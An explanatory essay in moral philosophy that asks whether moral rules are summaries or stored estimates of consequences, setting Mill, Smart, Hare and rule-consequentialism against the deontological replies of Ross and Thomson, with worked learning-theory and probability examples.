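# Are Moral Rules Summaries of Consequences? The Deontologist's Objection and the Replies to It

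## Rules, consequences and the idea of a stored estimate

Moral rules are general instructions about how to treat others, such as not to lie or kill and to keep promises. Most people accept such rules, but philosophers disagree about what makes them binding. According to one account, a moral rule is a stored estimate of consequences. Lying and killing have tended to turn out badly, and people store that result as a rule and reuse it because working out each new case would take too much effort or go wrong too often. On this account, the rule is binding because of the consequences it summarises. Deontologists object that rights and duties have grounds of their own, and that the account assumes what it needs to prove. The idea of a stored value comes from the study of learning and computation, where researchers often speak of "cached" values.

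### Consequentialism and deontology

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends, in the end, only on how good its consequences are. Its classic form is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, who held that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would produce a better balance of pleasure over pain. Later consequentialists have added other goods, such as knowledge or fairness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains that, for a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of its future effects on other people, and the fact that the agent promised matters only through those effects.

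Deontology is the family of views on which agents must do some acts, and must not do others, for reasons other than the value of the results. In the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are wrong however good their effects. A side constraint is a limit on what anyone may do to a person that holds even when crossing it would bring about better results. Not every deontologist treats constraints as unbreakable. Rawling, in *Deontology*, distinguishes absolute constraints from threshold constraints, which give way when enough is at stake, such as when killing one innocent person is the only way to save thousands. Rawling also points out that most deontologists accept a duty to make the world better but deny that it is the only duty.

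Rawling notes that a consequentialist can use "consequence" broadly, so that the outcome of an act includes the act itself and its history. Breaking a promise could then make an outcome worse even if nothing bad followed. The stored-estimate account mostly needs the narrower sense, in which consequences are what an act leads to. If the badness of promise-breaking lay in the breach itself, there would be little left to estimate from experience.

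### Criterion of rightness and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness states what makes acts right, whether or not anyone could use it to decide. A decision procedure is the method an agent uses to choose, and it can differ from the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to golf, where the laws of physics determine where the ball goes but golfers do not compute forces before a shot, and to investing, where someone who cares only about total return may still do best by buying an index fund. The classic utilitarians already made this distinction. Bentham did not expect people to run his calculus before every moral judgment, and Sidgwick wrote that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously aim at.

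Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, explains why a consequentialist would not simply calculate the expected value of each option, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An act with a 40% chance of +5 and a 60% chance of −3, for example, has an expected value of 0.2. The calculation requires an agent to know the options, their possible outcomes, and the value and probability of each outcome. Finding this out takes time and is sometimes impossible. Hooker imagines someone who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and loses forty-five minutes every working day by walking in the meantime. The lost time outweighs the difference between the bicycles. People also miscalculate, especially in a hurry, and bias their estimates in their own favour. And if everyone knew that others would steal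 or break their word whenever they calculated that doing so had the highest expected value, there would be very little trust, and people would spend much of their effort on protecting themselves.

For these reasons, Hooker writes, virtually all consequentialists recommend a decision procedure made up of common-sense rules, to which Hooker adds an overriding rule to prevent disasters. This procedure will sometimes lead to an act that is wrong by the consequentialist's own criterion. Suppose your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. Telling the truth won't cause a disaster, so you follow the rule against lying and admit it. The boss is annoyed, your relationship suffers, and a lie would have had better results. An act consequentialist, who judges each act by its own consequences, has to conclude that you followed the best procedure but did the wrong thing. Rule consequentialists,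 including Hooker, make the rules part of the criterion, so that an act is right if the rules with the best consequences permit it.

### Storing and recomputing

The theory of learning gives an exact form to the contrast between using a stored value and working out the present case. Take an agent whom people often ask questions, and who can either answer truthfully or decline. Score each result with a number, and let declining always score 0. One way for the agent to learn is to keep a single number V for the act type "answer truthfully" and to adjust it after every truthful answer:

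V ← V + α(outcome − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what happened and what the agent expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes each time. Suppose V starts at 0, α is 0.2 and every truthful answer has an outcome of +10. V then rises to 2, 3.6 and 4.88, and passes 9 after eleven answers. V is a running average that gives more weight to recent cases. The latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. The agent remembers none of the individual cases. It answers truthfully as long as V is at least 0.

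Model-free learning attaches value directly to acts from past reward and punishment, without representing what they lead to. Model-based learning builds a causal model and values acts by the outcomes the model predicts. Before answering a question, a model-based agent works through who is asking, what this person will do with the truth and what will follow from that. In *Models of morality*, Crockett (2013) describes this as a search through a decision tree and warns that it can become intractable when the tree has many branches. With four options at each step, a ten-step plan has 4<sup>10</sup> possible courses, just over a million, whereas a model-free agent compares only a few stored numbers.

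A model-free learner can still master long sequences of acts, because it can treat the value stored for the next act as if it were a reward. Value then passes back, step by step, from the final reward to the acts that lead up to it. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. The learner eventually stores a high value for an early act, but keeps no record of why that value is high.

A model-free agent adjusts slowly when the link between an act and its outcome changes. If V is 10 and truthful answers start to yield −10, V falls to 6, 2.8, 0.24 and then −1.81, so the agent gives four answers with bad outcomes before it stops. It then gets no more outcomes to learn from, so it would not find out if truth-telling became safe again. A model-based agent can change course as soon as its model includes the change, but it fails when the model is wrong or when it has to stop searching too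 early.

Suppose truthful answers score +10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, and declining to answer scores 0. Truthful answers average +4, so an agent with a small α will keep V near 4 and answer every time. An agent that always recognised the bad case would decline there and average +9. Suppose instead that it misjudges a share e of the cases, good and bad alike, and loses c points to the effort of each calculation. Its average drops to 9 − 14e − c, so the stored estimate does better once 14e + c is more than 5. If calculation takes no effort, this happens when the error rate exceeds about 36%. The case for storing therefore depends on how much effort calculation takes and how unreliable it is, and an agent that can calculate easily and accurately should do so.

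Psychologists can tell the two kinds of learning apart in animals with a devaluation experiment. They keep a rat on a restricted diet and train it to press a lever for food. Then they remove it from the apparatus, feed it until it loses interest in food, and immediately return it. Under some conditions the sated rat starts pressing the lever again. A model-based learner would have no reason to press, since its model links the lever to food it no longer wants. A model-free learner would still press, because training attached a high value to pressing and nothing has yet changed that value. Under other conditions rats behave as a model-based learner would, which suggests that they have both kinds of learning. Psychologists have since applied the distinction to human moral judgment, and Joshua Greene has used the rat example in an argument against deontological intuitions.

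### Four cases

A few stories recur in the debate. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, described the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen on it to a track with one. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a passer-by. In this switch case, a trolley is heading for five workmen, and you can throw a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Thomson thinks you may throw the switch, and most people agree. In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track beside a very heavy man. If you push him off, his body will stop the trolley, and he will die instead of the five. Everyone Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong, though later experiments have found a small minority in favour of it.

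The surgeon case has the same numbers. Two patients need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart, and all five will die today without transplants. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs, and he refuses. Everybody Thomson asked thought that the surgeon may not operate against his will. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the killing will stay secret, which removes the most obvious bad effects, such as patients becoming afraid of hospitals.

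The promise case comes from Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930). Keeping your promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good. Breaking it would produce 1,001 units for someone else, and all other effects are equal. Ross thought it clear that a gain of one unit does not free you from the promise, though a much larger gain might. A utilitarian can reply that the other effects are never equal, because keeping a promise strengthens general confidence in promises and breaking it weakens that confidence. If the gain in confidence is worth x and the loss y, keeping the promise is worth 1,000 + x and breaking it 1,001 − y, so keeping it is better if x + y is more than 1. Ross answered by increasing the benefit to the other person to 1,000 + x + y + z, where z is any positive amount, however small. After the loss of confidence, breaking the promise is worth 1,000 + x + z, which is z more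 than keeping it, so the utilitarian has to recommend breaking it. Ross added a case in which two men are dying alone together and one has made the other a promise. Nobody else's confidence is at stake, but Ross thought the duty remained.

The secret transplant and the deathbed promise resemble the devaluation experiment, because the philosopher takes away the benefits that normally come from following a rule and asks whether the rule still seems to bind. For most people it does. A defender of the stored-estimate account can compare this reaction to the rat's lever-pressing and say that the stored value has outlasted the reason for it. Some utilitarians reply to the transplant case in a similar way, arguing that moral intuitions evolved for normal situations and are unreliable in such a strange one. A deontologist will conclude instead that the benefits were never the whole reason for the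 rule, and the reaction alone is not enough to settle which explanation is right.

### Three claims about moral rules

The stored-estimate account is easy to accept or reject too quickly, because people often run together three claims about rules and outcomes.

The psychological claim is that people learned their moral rules from outcomes. Crockett suggests that children might find that hitting and pushing lead to punishment and upset other children, and hear warnings from adults, until the act itself takes on a negative value. But Crockett cautions against equating deontology with model-free learning. Typical deontological judgments probably come from several systems working together, including model-based planning and a reflex-like tendency to hold back when something bad seems likely.

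The practical claim is that following rules is a good way to get good outcomes. Hooker's points about ignorance, the effort of calculating consequences, bias and trust support it, and a deontologist can accept it. Ross did, at least for promises, writing that a system of making and keeping them has great advantages for general well-being.

The grounding claim is that outcomes make the rules binding. A ground is different from a cause of belief, as Ross's comparison with arithmetic helps to show. People learn that two and two make four by handling things like matches and balls, but the truth of the sum does not depend on those objects. Similarly, someone could learn from painful experience not to break promises and still be right that a promise binds because one person gave it to another. The grounding claim is also independent of the psychological and practical claims. A consequentialist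 could reject both, believing that people are excellent calculators and that most moral rules came from religious tradition, and still hold that only outcomes make acts right.

The deontologist therefore needs to deny only the grounding claim. Evidence that people learned their rules from rewards and punishments, or that the rules work well, refutes deontology only if a further argument connects a rule's origin or usefulness with its authority. The rat experiment does not supply that argument. The experimenters built the lever to deliver food, so the purpose of pressing it is not in dispute. Consequentialists and deontologists disagree about whether the rule against killing one patient to save five has a purpose in the same sense.

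## The case for reading moral rules as stored estimates of consequences

The stored-estimate account is much older than the learning theory behind its modern vocabulary. Utilitarians first used it to answer critics who said that nobody could work out which act does most for general happiness before having to act. Mill replied in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that there had been ample time, "namely, the whole past duration of the human species", in which people had learned what usually follows from different kinds of act. Someone tempted to rob or kill does not have to ask, as if for the first time, whether robbery and murder make people unhappy.

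Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of astronomical tables that sailors use to work out where they are. Navigation rests on astronomy even though sailors take the almanac to sea "ready calculated" instead of doing the astronomy there. In the same way, Mill wrote, people set out in life with their minds made up on the common questions of right and wrong.

Mill makes the psychological, practical and grounding claims. The psychological claim is that the rules are beliefs about the effects of acts, based mostly on other people's experience. Adults teach the rules to children, and law and public opinion enforce them, so a child can learn the estimate without experiencing the cases behind it. The practical claim is that people should normally use these rules instead of testing every act directly against the principle of happiness. The grounding claim is that happiness gives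 the rules their point, since they are only "landmarks and direction-posts" on the way to it. Mill therefore expected the rules to improve, and thought that philosophers could already find better ones on many subjects. John Rawls called this the "summary view" of rules.

### When a calculation disagrees with the rule

The real almanac gives the same answer as the full calculation, so a sailor never has to choose between them. Moral rules have exceptions, so Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, changed Mill's example. Suppose the sun, moon and planets behaved irregularly on rare occasions, so that the almanac's tables were right in only 99% of cases, while a long direct calculation was always right. Sailors in a hurry would sensibly use the tables. But it would be absurd to do the calculation, find that it disagreed with the tables and follow the tables anyway. Smart thought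 it just as absurd to keep a moral rule when you know that breaking it this time will prevent misery, and he called this "superstitious rule-worship".

Smart treats moral rules as rules of thumb that save time and guard against bias but do not in themselves justify any act. This view combines the grounding claim, in its plainest form, with the practical claim. Smart thinks ordinary morality also contains superstition, confusion and some bad elements, and so relies much less on the psychological claim.

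Smart accepted that sailors might reasonably rely on the tables if they were likely enough to make mistakes in the long calculation. If the tables are wrong in 1% of cases, and errors in the tables and the calculations are independent, a sailor should trust a conflicting calculation only if such calculations are wrong less than 1% of the time. Moral calculations are rarely that accurate. Smart's example is an unhappily married man considering divorce, who will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children.

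An agent can sometimes combine the rule with a fresh calculation instead of choosing between them. Suppose each case is scored by how much better or worse it is to break a promise than to keep it, with negative numbers meaning that breaking it is worse. Across past cases, the scores have a mean of −10, which is the stored estimate, and a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5. The agent now estimates that breaking one particular promise would score +4. The agent's estimates have an error variance of 100, so they typically miss by about 10 points.

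If the true scores and the errors both follow a bell curve, and the errors are independent and not biased in either direction, the best method is to weight each number by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The rule has a precision of 1/25, or 0.04, and the agent's own estimate has a precision of 1/100, or 0.01:

(−10 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.01) / (0.04 + 0.01) = −7.2

The agent should keep the promise. Breaking promises usually turns out badly, so an unreliable sign that this one is different is more likely to be a mistake than a real exception. If the agent's estimates had an error variance of only 4, their precision would be 0.25:

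(−10 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.25) / (0.04 + 0.25) ≈ +2.1

Now the agent should break the promise, although the promise and the estimate are the same as before. Only the agent's accuracy has changed, and the recommendation switches at an error variance of 10.

| Error variance of the agent's estimate | Weight on the rule | Combined estimate | Estimate needed to justify breaking | Share of all promises the agent would break |
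|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | −7.2 | above +40 | 0.0004% |
| 25 | 50% | −3.0 | above +10 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 14% | +2.1 | above +1.6 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 0% | +4.0 | above 0 | 2.3% |

An agent with poor judgment that used this method would break only about one promise in 250,000, so it would look like someone who thinks promises are unbreakable. Treating the rule as an estimate means that it loses authority as the agent's predictions improve, and has none for a perfect predictor. The perfect predictor would still keep nearly 98% of its promises, but only because keeping each of them had the better result.

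An agent who can calculate precisely but not impartially still has good reason to follow the rule, because greater precision does not remove a bias. Suppose self-interest raises the agent's estimates by 6 points on average. An estimate of +4 should then count as −2, and the combined figure is −3.1 even with an error variance of 4.

Hare (1978), in *Moral Conflicts*, described two extreme kinds of moral thinker. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, surveys every consequence in a moment and needs no moral rules. The prole, whose name comes from George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically and has to take rules from other people. Everyone is a mixture of the two. Hare thought that how far a person should rely on rules depends on that person's powers of thought and character, so philosophy cannot give a general answer. For Hare, the right act is whatever the archangel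 would choose, and the intuitions people get from their upbringing are "a working approximation" to it.

A more recent essay, *Deontology and virtue ethics as "effective theories" of consequentialist ethics*, places human beings close to the prole's end. It compares deontology to Newtonian mechanics. Physicists have had quantum mechanics for a century, but they still simulate molecules with largely Newtonian methods because the full quantum calculation would take too long. Anyone using a pocket calculator to work out how to aim a gun should use Newtonian mechanics too. The effects of a single act are hard to predict and to check afterwards, more so than the effects of following a rule many times. So if a clever argument about consequences favours breaking a sensible rule, such as the one against lying, the argument probably contains a mistake. The essay mentions organisers who decide whom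 to spend time with by estimating how likely each person is to become a committed member of their movement. Some of the people these organisers most want to reach would refuse to talk to them if they knew about this.

This claim is practical and conditional. The essay gives consequentialists a reason to take deontological intuitions seriously, but it does not argue that consequentialism is true.

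### Rules with feelings behind them

Hare disliked the term "rule of thumb" for moral rules. An engineer can ignore a rule of thumb without guilt, but a well-brought-up person feels compunction about telling a lie even when the lie is right. Hare imagined smuggling a woman out of East Germany in a trunk and lying to the border guards about what was in it. The lie is plainly right, but Hare would still feel guilty, and he would be a morally worse man if he didn't. People under pressure easily "cook" their reasoning in their own favour, as Hare put it, and strong feelings make a rule harder to argue away.

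The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains this with two measures of a principle. Its observance utility is the good that comes from acting on it, and its acceptance utility is, roughly, the good that comes from intending to act on it. A principle that permits adultery when a marriage is already breaking up might do more good than a simple ban if everyone applied it correctly. But people who want an affair easily convince themselves that a marriage is breaking up, so the simple ban may be the better principle to accept. The practical claim is therefore partly about which rules people can keep when tempted.

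Bernard Williams objected that nobody can keep up both levels of thinking at once. Someone who recoils from killing an innocent person cannot see the situation in the same way while also regarding that reaction as a means of producing good outcomes. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of war at once. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this answer works for rules of thumb, but Hare had stopped describing moral rules as rules of thumb. A commander who departs from a principle of war for good reason has no cause for guilt. If a moral rule depends on guilt to be effective, knowing that the rule is only an approximation could weaken it just when temptation is strongest.

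Smart dealt with a similar tension by separating the value of an act from the value of praising it. In one of his examples, a man dives into a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938 and rescues a drowning stranger, who turns out to be Adolf Hitler. Smart thought the rescue was wrong because of its results, but that people should praise it because praise encourages courage that usually does good. In another example, someone promises a friend dying on a desert island to give the friend's fortune to a jockey club. Nobody else knows of the promise, and a hospital could do more good with the money. Smart expected that in practice the person would keep the promise out of habit. He still thought the right act was to give the money to the hospital, though anyone who found out would be right to condemn it.

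The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell has suggested another option, deontic fictionalism, for people who find it hard to think on two levels. Some religious people keep the practices of their faith without believing that its doctrines are literally true. A deontic fictionalist similarly acts as if deontology were true because doing so has good results. They can say that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong, and silently add "according to deontology". Chappell himself prefers to follow rules such as the one against violating rights while remembering that they are justified by their results. Both options combine the practical claim with the grounding claim, and neither depends on how people came to have the rules. It is unclear whether a fiction can help a person resist strong temptation, and the answer may vary between people.

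### Arguments for the grounding claim

Smart appealed to the reader's benevolence to move from a rule's usefulness to its authority. He asked what could justify keeping a rule when you have calculated, with complete confidence, that breaking it will prevent misery. The question is persuasive if you think that rules exist only to prevent misery, but someone who thinks that the dying friend had a claim to have the promise kept can answer that this claim justifies keeping it.

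Hare's argument starts from the meaning of moral words. If you judge that someone ought to do something, you have to make the same judgment about every exactly similar situation, including imaginary ones in which you are in each of the other people's positions. Hare concluded that you could accept only a judgment that does the best overall for everyone, which is the judgment a utilitarian would make. This argument does not depend on how people learned their rules. The disputed step is from considering everyone's position to adding up their gains and losses. You could imagine being each of the six people in the surgeon case and still hold that surgeons ought never to take organs by force. To exclude that answer, Hare needs to show that the logic of "ought" requires adding up gains and losses.

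In *Is Deontology a Heuristic?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013) considered whether deontological intuitions could be heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard question with an easier one. For example, people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Most people therefore guess that four pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-last letter, which is impossible because every word ending in "ing" has "n" in that place. Deontological intuitions could similarly be shortcuts for estimating which acts have good consequences. People might have a rule against throwing innocent people to their deaths that works well in almost every case but fails in the footbridge case.

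Sunstein thought the psychological evidence was consistent with this idea but could not establish it. Counting the words on the four pages shows that the shortcut gave the wrong answer, but there is no agreed way to check the belief that torture is wrong even when it has good consequences. Classifying that belief as a misfiring heuristic first requires a moral argument that consequences are the right standard. Sunstein therefore took the psychological claim seriously and expected deontological intuitions to work well in most cases, but left the grounding claim open.

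Some writers on internet forums have tried to do without the moral argument by deriving deontology from scratch. They imagine an agent that cares only about the state of the world and has limited time to think. It notices that stealing usually makes enemies and sharing food usually makes friends, whoever does it and wherever it happens. It starts to judge kinds of act directly, and ends up with something very like ordinary morality, though its goals have never changed. The derivation supports the practical claim by showing how a consequentialist could come to need rules. It does not show that people are agents of this kind, since an agent that cared about keeping its word for its own sake would also have a rule about promises. One argument that people are such agents is that they give up their rules when they see that the rules no longer do any good. They often do this with outdated customs,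 but the reactions to the secret transplant and the deathbed promise suggest that they keep some rules even then.

### What the account explains

The account easily explains why moral rules have exceptions. A stored estimate is an average, and an average is wrong about some cases. Mill thought it right to lie to keep information from a criminal, or bad news from someone dangerously ill, if nothing else would prevent great harm. He also wanted people to recognise such exceptions openly and define their limits, so that justified lies would damage general trust as little as possible.

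But on this account the desert-island promise and the secret transplant should be exceptions as well, and most people reject at least the transplant. Hare replied that moral intuitions are sound because they give good results in common cases. Suppose that seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, for instance when a driver would otherwise have been thrown clear of a burning car. It is still rational to adopt the rule of always wearing one, and describing one of the exceptions doesn't refute the rule. Similarly, Hare argued, a well-brought-up person will feel repugnance at breaking a moral rule even in a strange case where breaking it is right, so the repugnance is no evidence against utilitarianism. This argument doesn't show that the intuition against the transplant is mistaken, however.

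Changes in morality also make sense if moral rules are estimates. Visiting a sick friend is usually kind, but during an epidemic it may wrong the neighbours, because the usual results of visiting have changed. Mill held that moral rules, like those of any practical art, can keep improving as people learn more about the effects of acts. But a deontologist can say that the duty not to endanger others has stayed the same and now applies to new facts, so cases like this favour the account only a little.

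The account does better at explaining why moral rules mostly do good. If people kept rules because of their results, we should expect those results to be good. Sidgwick, in a passage that Sunstein quotes, went further and claimed that an estimate of consequences broadly supports the rules of common-sense morality, supports the qualifications that people generally accept, and settles many points on which common sense is vague. Deontologists can also explain part of this, since people tend to fare better when others respect them and keep promises to them. But if Sidgwick was right, deontologists would need to add something to explain why the accepted qualifications also follow the consequences.

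Finally, the account provides a way to settle conflicts between rules. In an example of Hare's, he has promised the children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for a single afternoon and hopes for a tour of Oxford. The rule about keeping promises then conflicts with the rule about being kind to friends. If each rule has its own authority, Mill argued, there is no "common umpire" to decide between them, whereas estimates of consequences are all on one scale. Hooker makes the related point that if two theories fit our moral convictions about equally well, we should prefer the one that assumes less. That helps the stored-estimate account only if it fits about as well as its rival, and deontologists think it doesn't because of cases like the transplant.

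### Rule-consequentialism

Unlike Smart and Hare, rule-consequentialists include general rules in the criterion of rightness. On their view, a rule chosen for its results determines which acts are right, even when breaking it would do more good in a particular case. Some of what Mill wrote fits this view better than Smart's. He said that when people are obliged to refrain from an act that might be beneficial in the particular case, it is because such acts would be harmful if people generally did them.

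In Hooker's version, the test for a set of rules is what would happen if everyone internalised it, which means having motives and habits that match the rules as well as knowing them. The test includes effects that do not come from anyone's acts. For example, a rule against taking a special interest in your own children would distress many parents before they had done anything to comply with it. The test also counts the effort of teaching the rules, which is greater for long, complicated or very demanding codes and beyond some point outweighs the benefit. Besides the common-sense prohibitions and the rule to prevent disasters, Hooker expects the best code to contain special duties to children and friends and a limited duty to help others.

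In the promise example, the agent with an error variance of 4 expected to gain about two points by breaking the promise. An act consequentialist who goes by expected results would say to break it. Hooker's view implies that the agent should keep it, because losing two points is not a disaster. Unusual skill at forecasting doesn't exempt the agent, since the rules have to suit everyone. The best code might come to include more exceptions if everyone's predictions improved, but not if only one person's did.

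Smart's charge of rule-worship applies directly to this view. If a rule matters only for its good results, it seems strange to follow it when you know that breaking it would have better ones. Hooker can reply that the reason to accept rule-consequentialism is that it fits our moral convictions and assumes little, so a rule-consequentialist need not start from the aim of producing as much good as possible.

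Hare raised a different objection, which David Lyons had also made. If rules can be as specific as we like, we can add every exception that would improve the results, and rule-consequentialism will then permit the same acts as act consequentialism. Hooker counts the difficulty of teaching a code against it, which prevents this result for human beings, who could never learn so many exceptions. It would not prevent it in a society of archangels, who could learn a code of any length without effort. So under rule-consequentialism too, the familiar simple rules depend on human limits, though these are the limits of people in general rather than of the person deciding.

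## The case that rights and duties have grounds of their own

Hare's archangel foresees every consequence, so it does not need rules that summarize them. Deontologists think it would still have a duty to keep a promise, apart from the results of keeping it, and a duty to get a patient's consent before taking his kidney. They disagree about what creates such duties. Some point to what people have already done, and others to the claims people have on one another, the worth of a person, or the fact that each person has a separate life.

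### Duties that come from the past

Ross noticed that people who keep a promise out of duty usually do so because they promised, and rarely think about the total results. He accepted their reason. He thought that making a promise puts you in a new relation to one person, and that this relation creates a duty to that person.

Other past acts create duties too. Wronging someone gives you a duty of reparation, and receiving a service from someone gives you a duty of gratitude. Ross counted truthfulness as a form of fidelity, because people who enter a conversation implicitly undertake not to lie in it. His provisional list also includes a duty to improve other people's lives and a stricter duty not to harm them. Ross thought the utilitarians of his day treated your neighbours only as people you might benefit, when they may also be your creditors, your children or people you have made promises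 to. Each of these relations can give you a duty.

Ross called these prima facie duties, by which he meant real moral considerations that stronger ones can outweigh. He compared them to physical forces. Gravity pulls a body one way, but how the body moves depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, if you miss an appointment because you stopped to help accident victims, your act tends to be wrong because it breaks a promise and right because it relieves distress. Your actual duty depends on all such features together.

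An encyclopedia entry, *ROSS, William David (1877-1971)*, retells the promise case as a story about two harvests. Ted has promised to help Ed bring in his crops, which would produce 1,000 units of good, but helping Belinda instead would produce 1,001. Ross thought Ted should keep his promise. If both options would produce 1,000 units, someone who cared only about the total would have no preference, but Ross would not hesitate to keep the promise. Ross also considered a case in which Ted could do Ed himself 1,001 units of good by breaking the promise. He thought the promise still held, even though Ed would not be losing out to Belinda. He inferred that being right and having the best results are different properties, and that the results are not what makes it right to keep a promise.

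Ross stipulates both totals in the example, so there is no error for the rule about promises to correct. If the rule were only a stored estimate, it should have no weight here, and Ted should go to Belinda.

A defender of the stored-estimate account can doubt that readers accept the stipulation. Nobody has compared the value of two harvests to within 0.1%, so readers may still treat a difference of one unit as noise. This is plausible for a single unit but less so for larger gains, and Ross held that only a much larger gain would free Ted.

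Ross also asked how anyone could know that right acts always have the best results. He didn't find it self-evident, and he knew of no proof. The remaining method was to take a wide range of acts that people judge to be right and trace their effects on everyone, far into the future, which nobody had tried. Yet people are certain that a promise gives them some reason to keep it, and much less certain that keeping promises has the best results, so Ross thought the certainty could not depend on the results. This inference is questionable because a model-free learner stores a value without the cases behind it, so a person could feel sure of a rule without knowing what evidence had once supported it.

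Consequentialists can also reply by using "consequence" in the broad sense that Rawling describes and counting the breach itself as bad. If the breach subtracts 5 units, helping Belinda is worth only 996, and Ted should help Ed. This reply brings consequentialism closer to Ross because the 5 units do not depend on results, so the rule is no longer just a stored estimate. It also implies that Ted should break his promise if that would stop several other people from breaking theirs.

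### Claims and complaints

In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) examined what it means to have a duty to a particular person. If Ed has a claim against Ted, Ted has a duty to Ed that he does not have to people in general. Thomson developed this idea from the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld, and suggested that a claim simply is a certain kind of constraint on another person's behaviour.

People ought to do many things that nobody has a claim to. In one of Thomson's examples, Alfred's pencil breaks while he is taking notes at a lecture. Bert has plenty of pencils and ought to lend him one, but Alfred has no claim to it. If Bert refuses, he is being unkind, and Alfred may think less of him. If Bert had promised him the pencil and then refused, Alfred could complain that Bert had failed to give him something he had a right to. A stored estimate leaves out this difference, because the numbers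 it attaches to lending and refusing could be the same whether or not Alfred has a claim.

A consequentialist can still explain why people give the victim of a broken promise a special right to complain. The victim is usually the first to know about the breach, knows how much harm it did, and has the strongest motive to object. If everybody policed everybody else's promises, they would waste a great deal of effort. A rule that leaves most complaints to the victim is therefore useful.

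This explains who should complain, but it explains less well what the complaint is about. Some consequentialists say that the surgeon must not take the young man's organs because secrets always come out, and people would then stop trusting doctors, miss their check-ups and die of cancers that doctors could have caught early. Thomson thought it very optimistic to assume that secrets always come out. She argued that even if they did, this would be the wrong explanation, because what the surgeon does to the young man makes the operation wrong.

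A consequentialist counts the young man's death as a loss, but the five lives saved outweigh it, so the case against operating has to come from the patients who would avoid their doctors. The young man could then object only on their behalf. This is a serious problem for the grounding claim, at least for anyone who shares Thomson's view of the case. She treated the wrongness of the operation as a fact that a moral theory has to fit, and did not try to prove it.

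### Consent and release

A person who has a claim can usually give it up. If Ed releases Ted from the promise, Ted can help Belinda without wronging anybody, but Belinda cannot release him, no matter how much she would gain.

One consequentialist explanation is that a release is evidence. People tend to know their own interests, so if Ed says he can manage without help, breaking the promise will probably do little harm. This also explains why a release does not count if the person giving it is drugged or confused, a point on which Thomson agrees. But if consent matters only as evidence, good evidence from elsewhere should work just as well. Suppose Ted already knows that he can do Ed 1,001 units of good by doing something other than what he promised. Ted would learn nothing new about the results from Ed's agreement, yet it seems that he should ask for it. And if Ed refuses only out of stubbornness,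 Ted still has to keep the promise.

Consequentialists can do better by defending Ed's power to refuse. People often misjudge what is good for others, particularly when they want to get out of a promise, so a rule that leaves the decision to Ed will have better results than one that leaves it to Ted. This explains ordinary cases well, but it makes Ed's authority depend on Ted's fallibility, so an archangel, who never misjudges, would not need to ask Ed.

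### Paying for a justified breach

Ross thought that an agent who breaks a promise for something more important should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should make it up to the other person somehow. Hare could explain the feeling as the by-product of a useful upbringing, as he did with guilt about a justified lie. Thomson based her argument on what the agent still has to do, not on the feeling. She thought guilt was out of place when the agent had done nothing wrong, and she was suspicious of theories that depend on telling guilt apart from regret.

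Suppose a manufacturer has contracted to deliver 100 widgets to company C on Friday and then agrees to deliver another 100 to company D on the same day. A supplier fails to deliver, so the manufacturer will have only 100 widgets. C will lose $1,000 if it doesn't get its widgets, and D will lose $800 if it doesn't get its own. Supplying C may be quite right, but Thomson argues that the manufacturer should first warn both companies and try to buy a release from one of them, and neither has to grant it for free. If there is no time to negotiate, the manufacturer should supply C and then pay at least part of D's loss. The simplest explanation is that both companies have a claim, including the one that gets no widgets.

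Thomson describes such an act as infringing a claim. An agent violates a claim, and wrongs the person who has it, only if the agent ought not to have infringed it. The distinction also applies where nobody has made a promise. If your child is seriously ill and the quickest way to the hospital crosses a farmer's land, you may drive across it. But if you ruin plants that the farmer depends on, you should pay for at least some of them, since the emergency was yours.

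American law has a well-known case of this kind, *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Company* (1910), which Thomson retells with simplified details. A ship was due to leave a dock when a violent storm arrived. The shipowner kept the ship there, and it repeatedly struck and damaged the dock. The court found that the shipowner had acted "prudently and advisedly" but still had to pay for the damage.

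A consequentialist can explain this decision very well. Suppose that staying would do $500 of damage to the dock, and that leaving would carry a 10% risk of losing a ship worth $50,000. The expected loss from leaving is $5,000, so the ship should stay. If shipowners have to pay for the damage, they will stay only when the expected saving is greater than the damage, which is what a consequentialist would want. But paying the $500 into a public fund would give them the same motive, so a consequentialist has to add a further benefit, such as encouraging people to build docks, to explain why the money should go to the dockowner. The claim explains in one step why the shipowner has to pay and who should receive the money. This is only a modest advantage, because the consequentialist's explanation is also plausible.

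Some philosophers who believe in rights reject Thomson's account. Shafer-Landau, discussing whether one right can override another, considers the view that rights have exceptions written into them. On this view, if someone needs to use your cabin in an emergency, your property right never covered that situation, so the intruder does not infringe it. Joel Feinberg objected that nobody has fully specified even one such right, and that people would not know which rights they had. Thomson objected that these rights would explain nothing, because you would have to work out what people ought to do before you could tell what rights they had.

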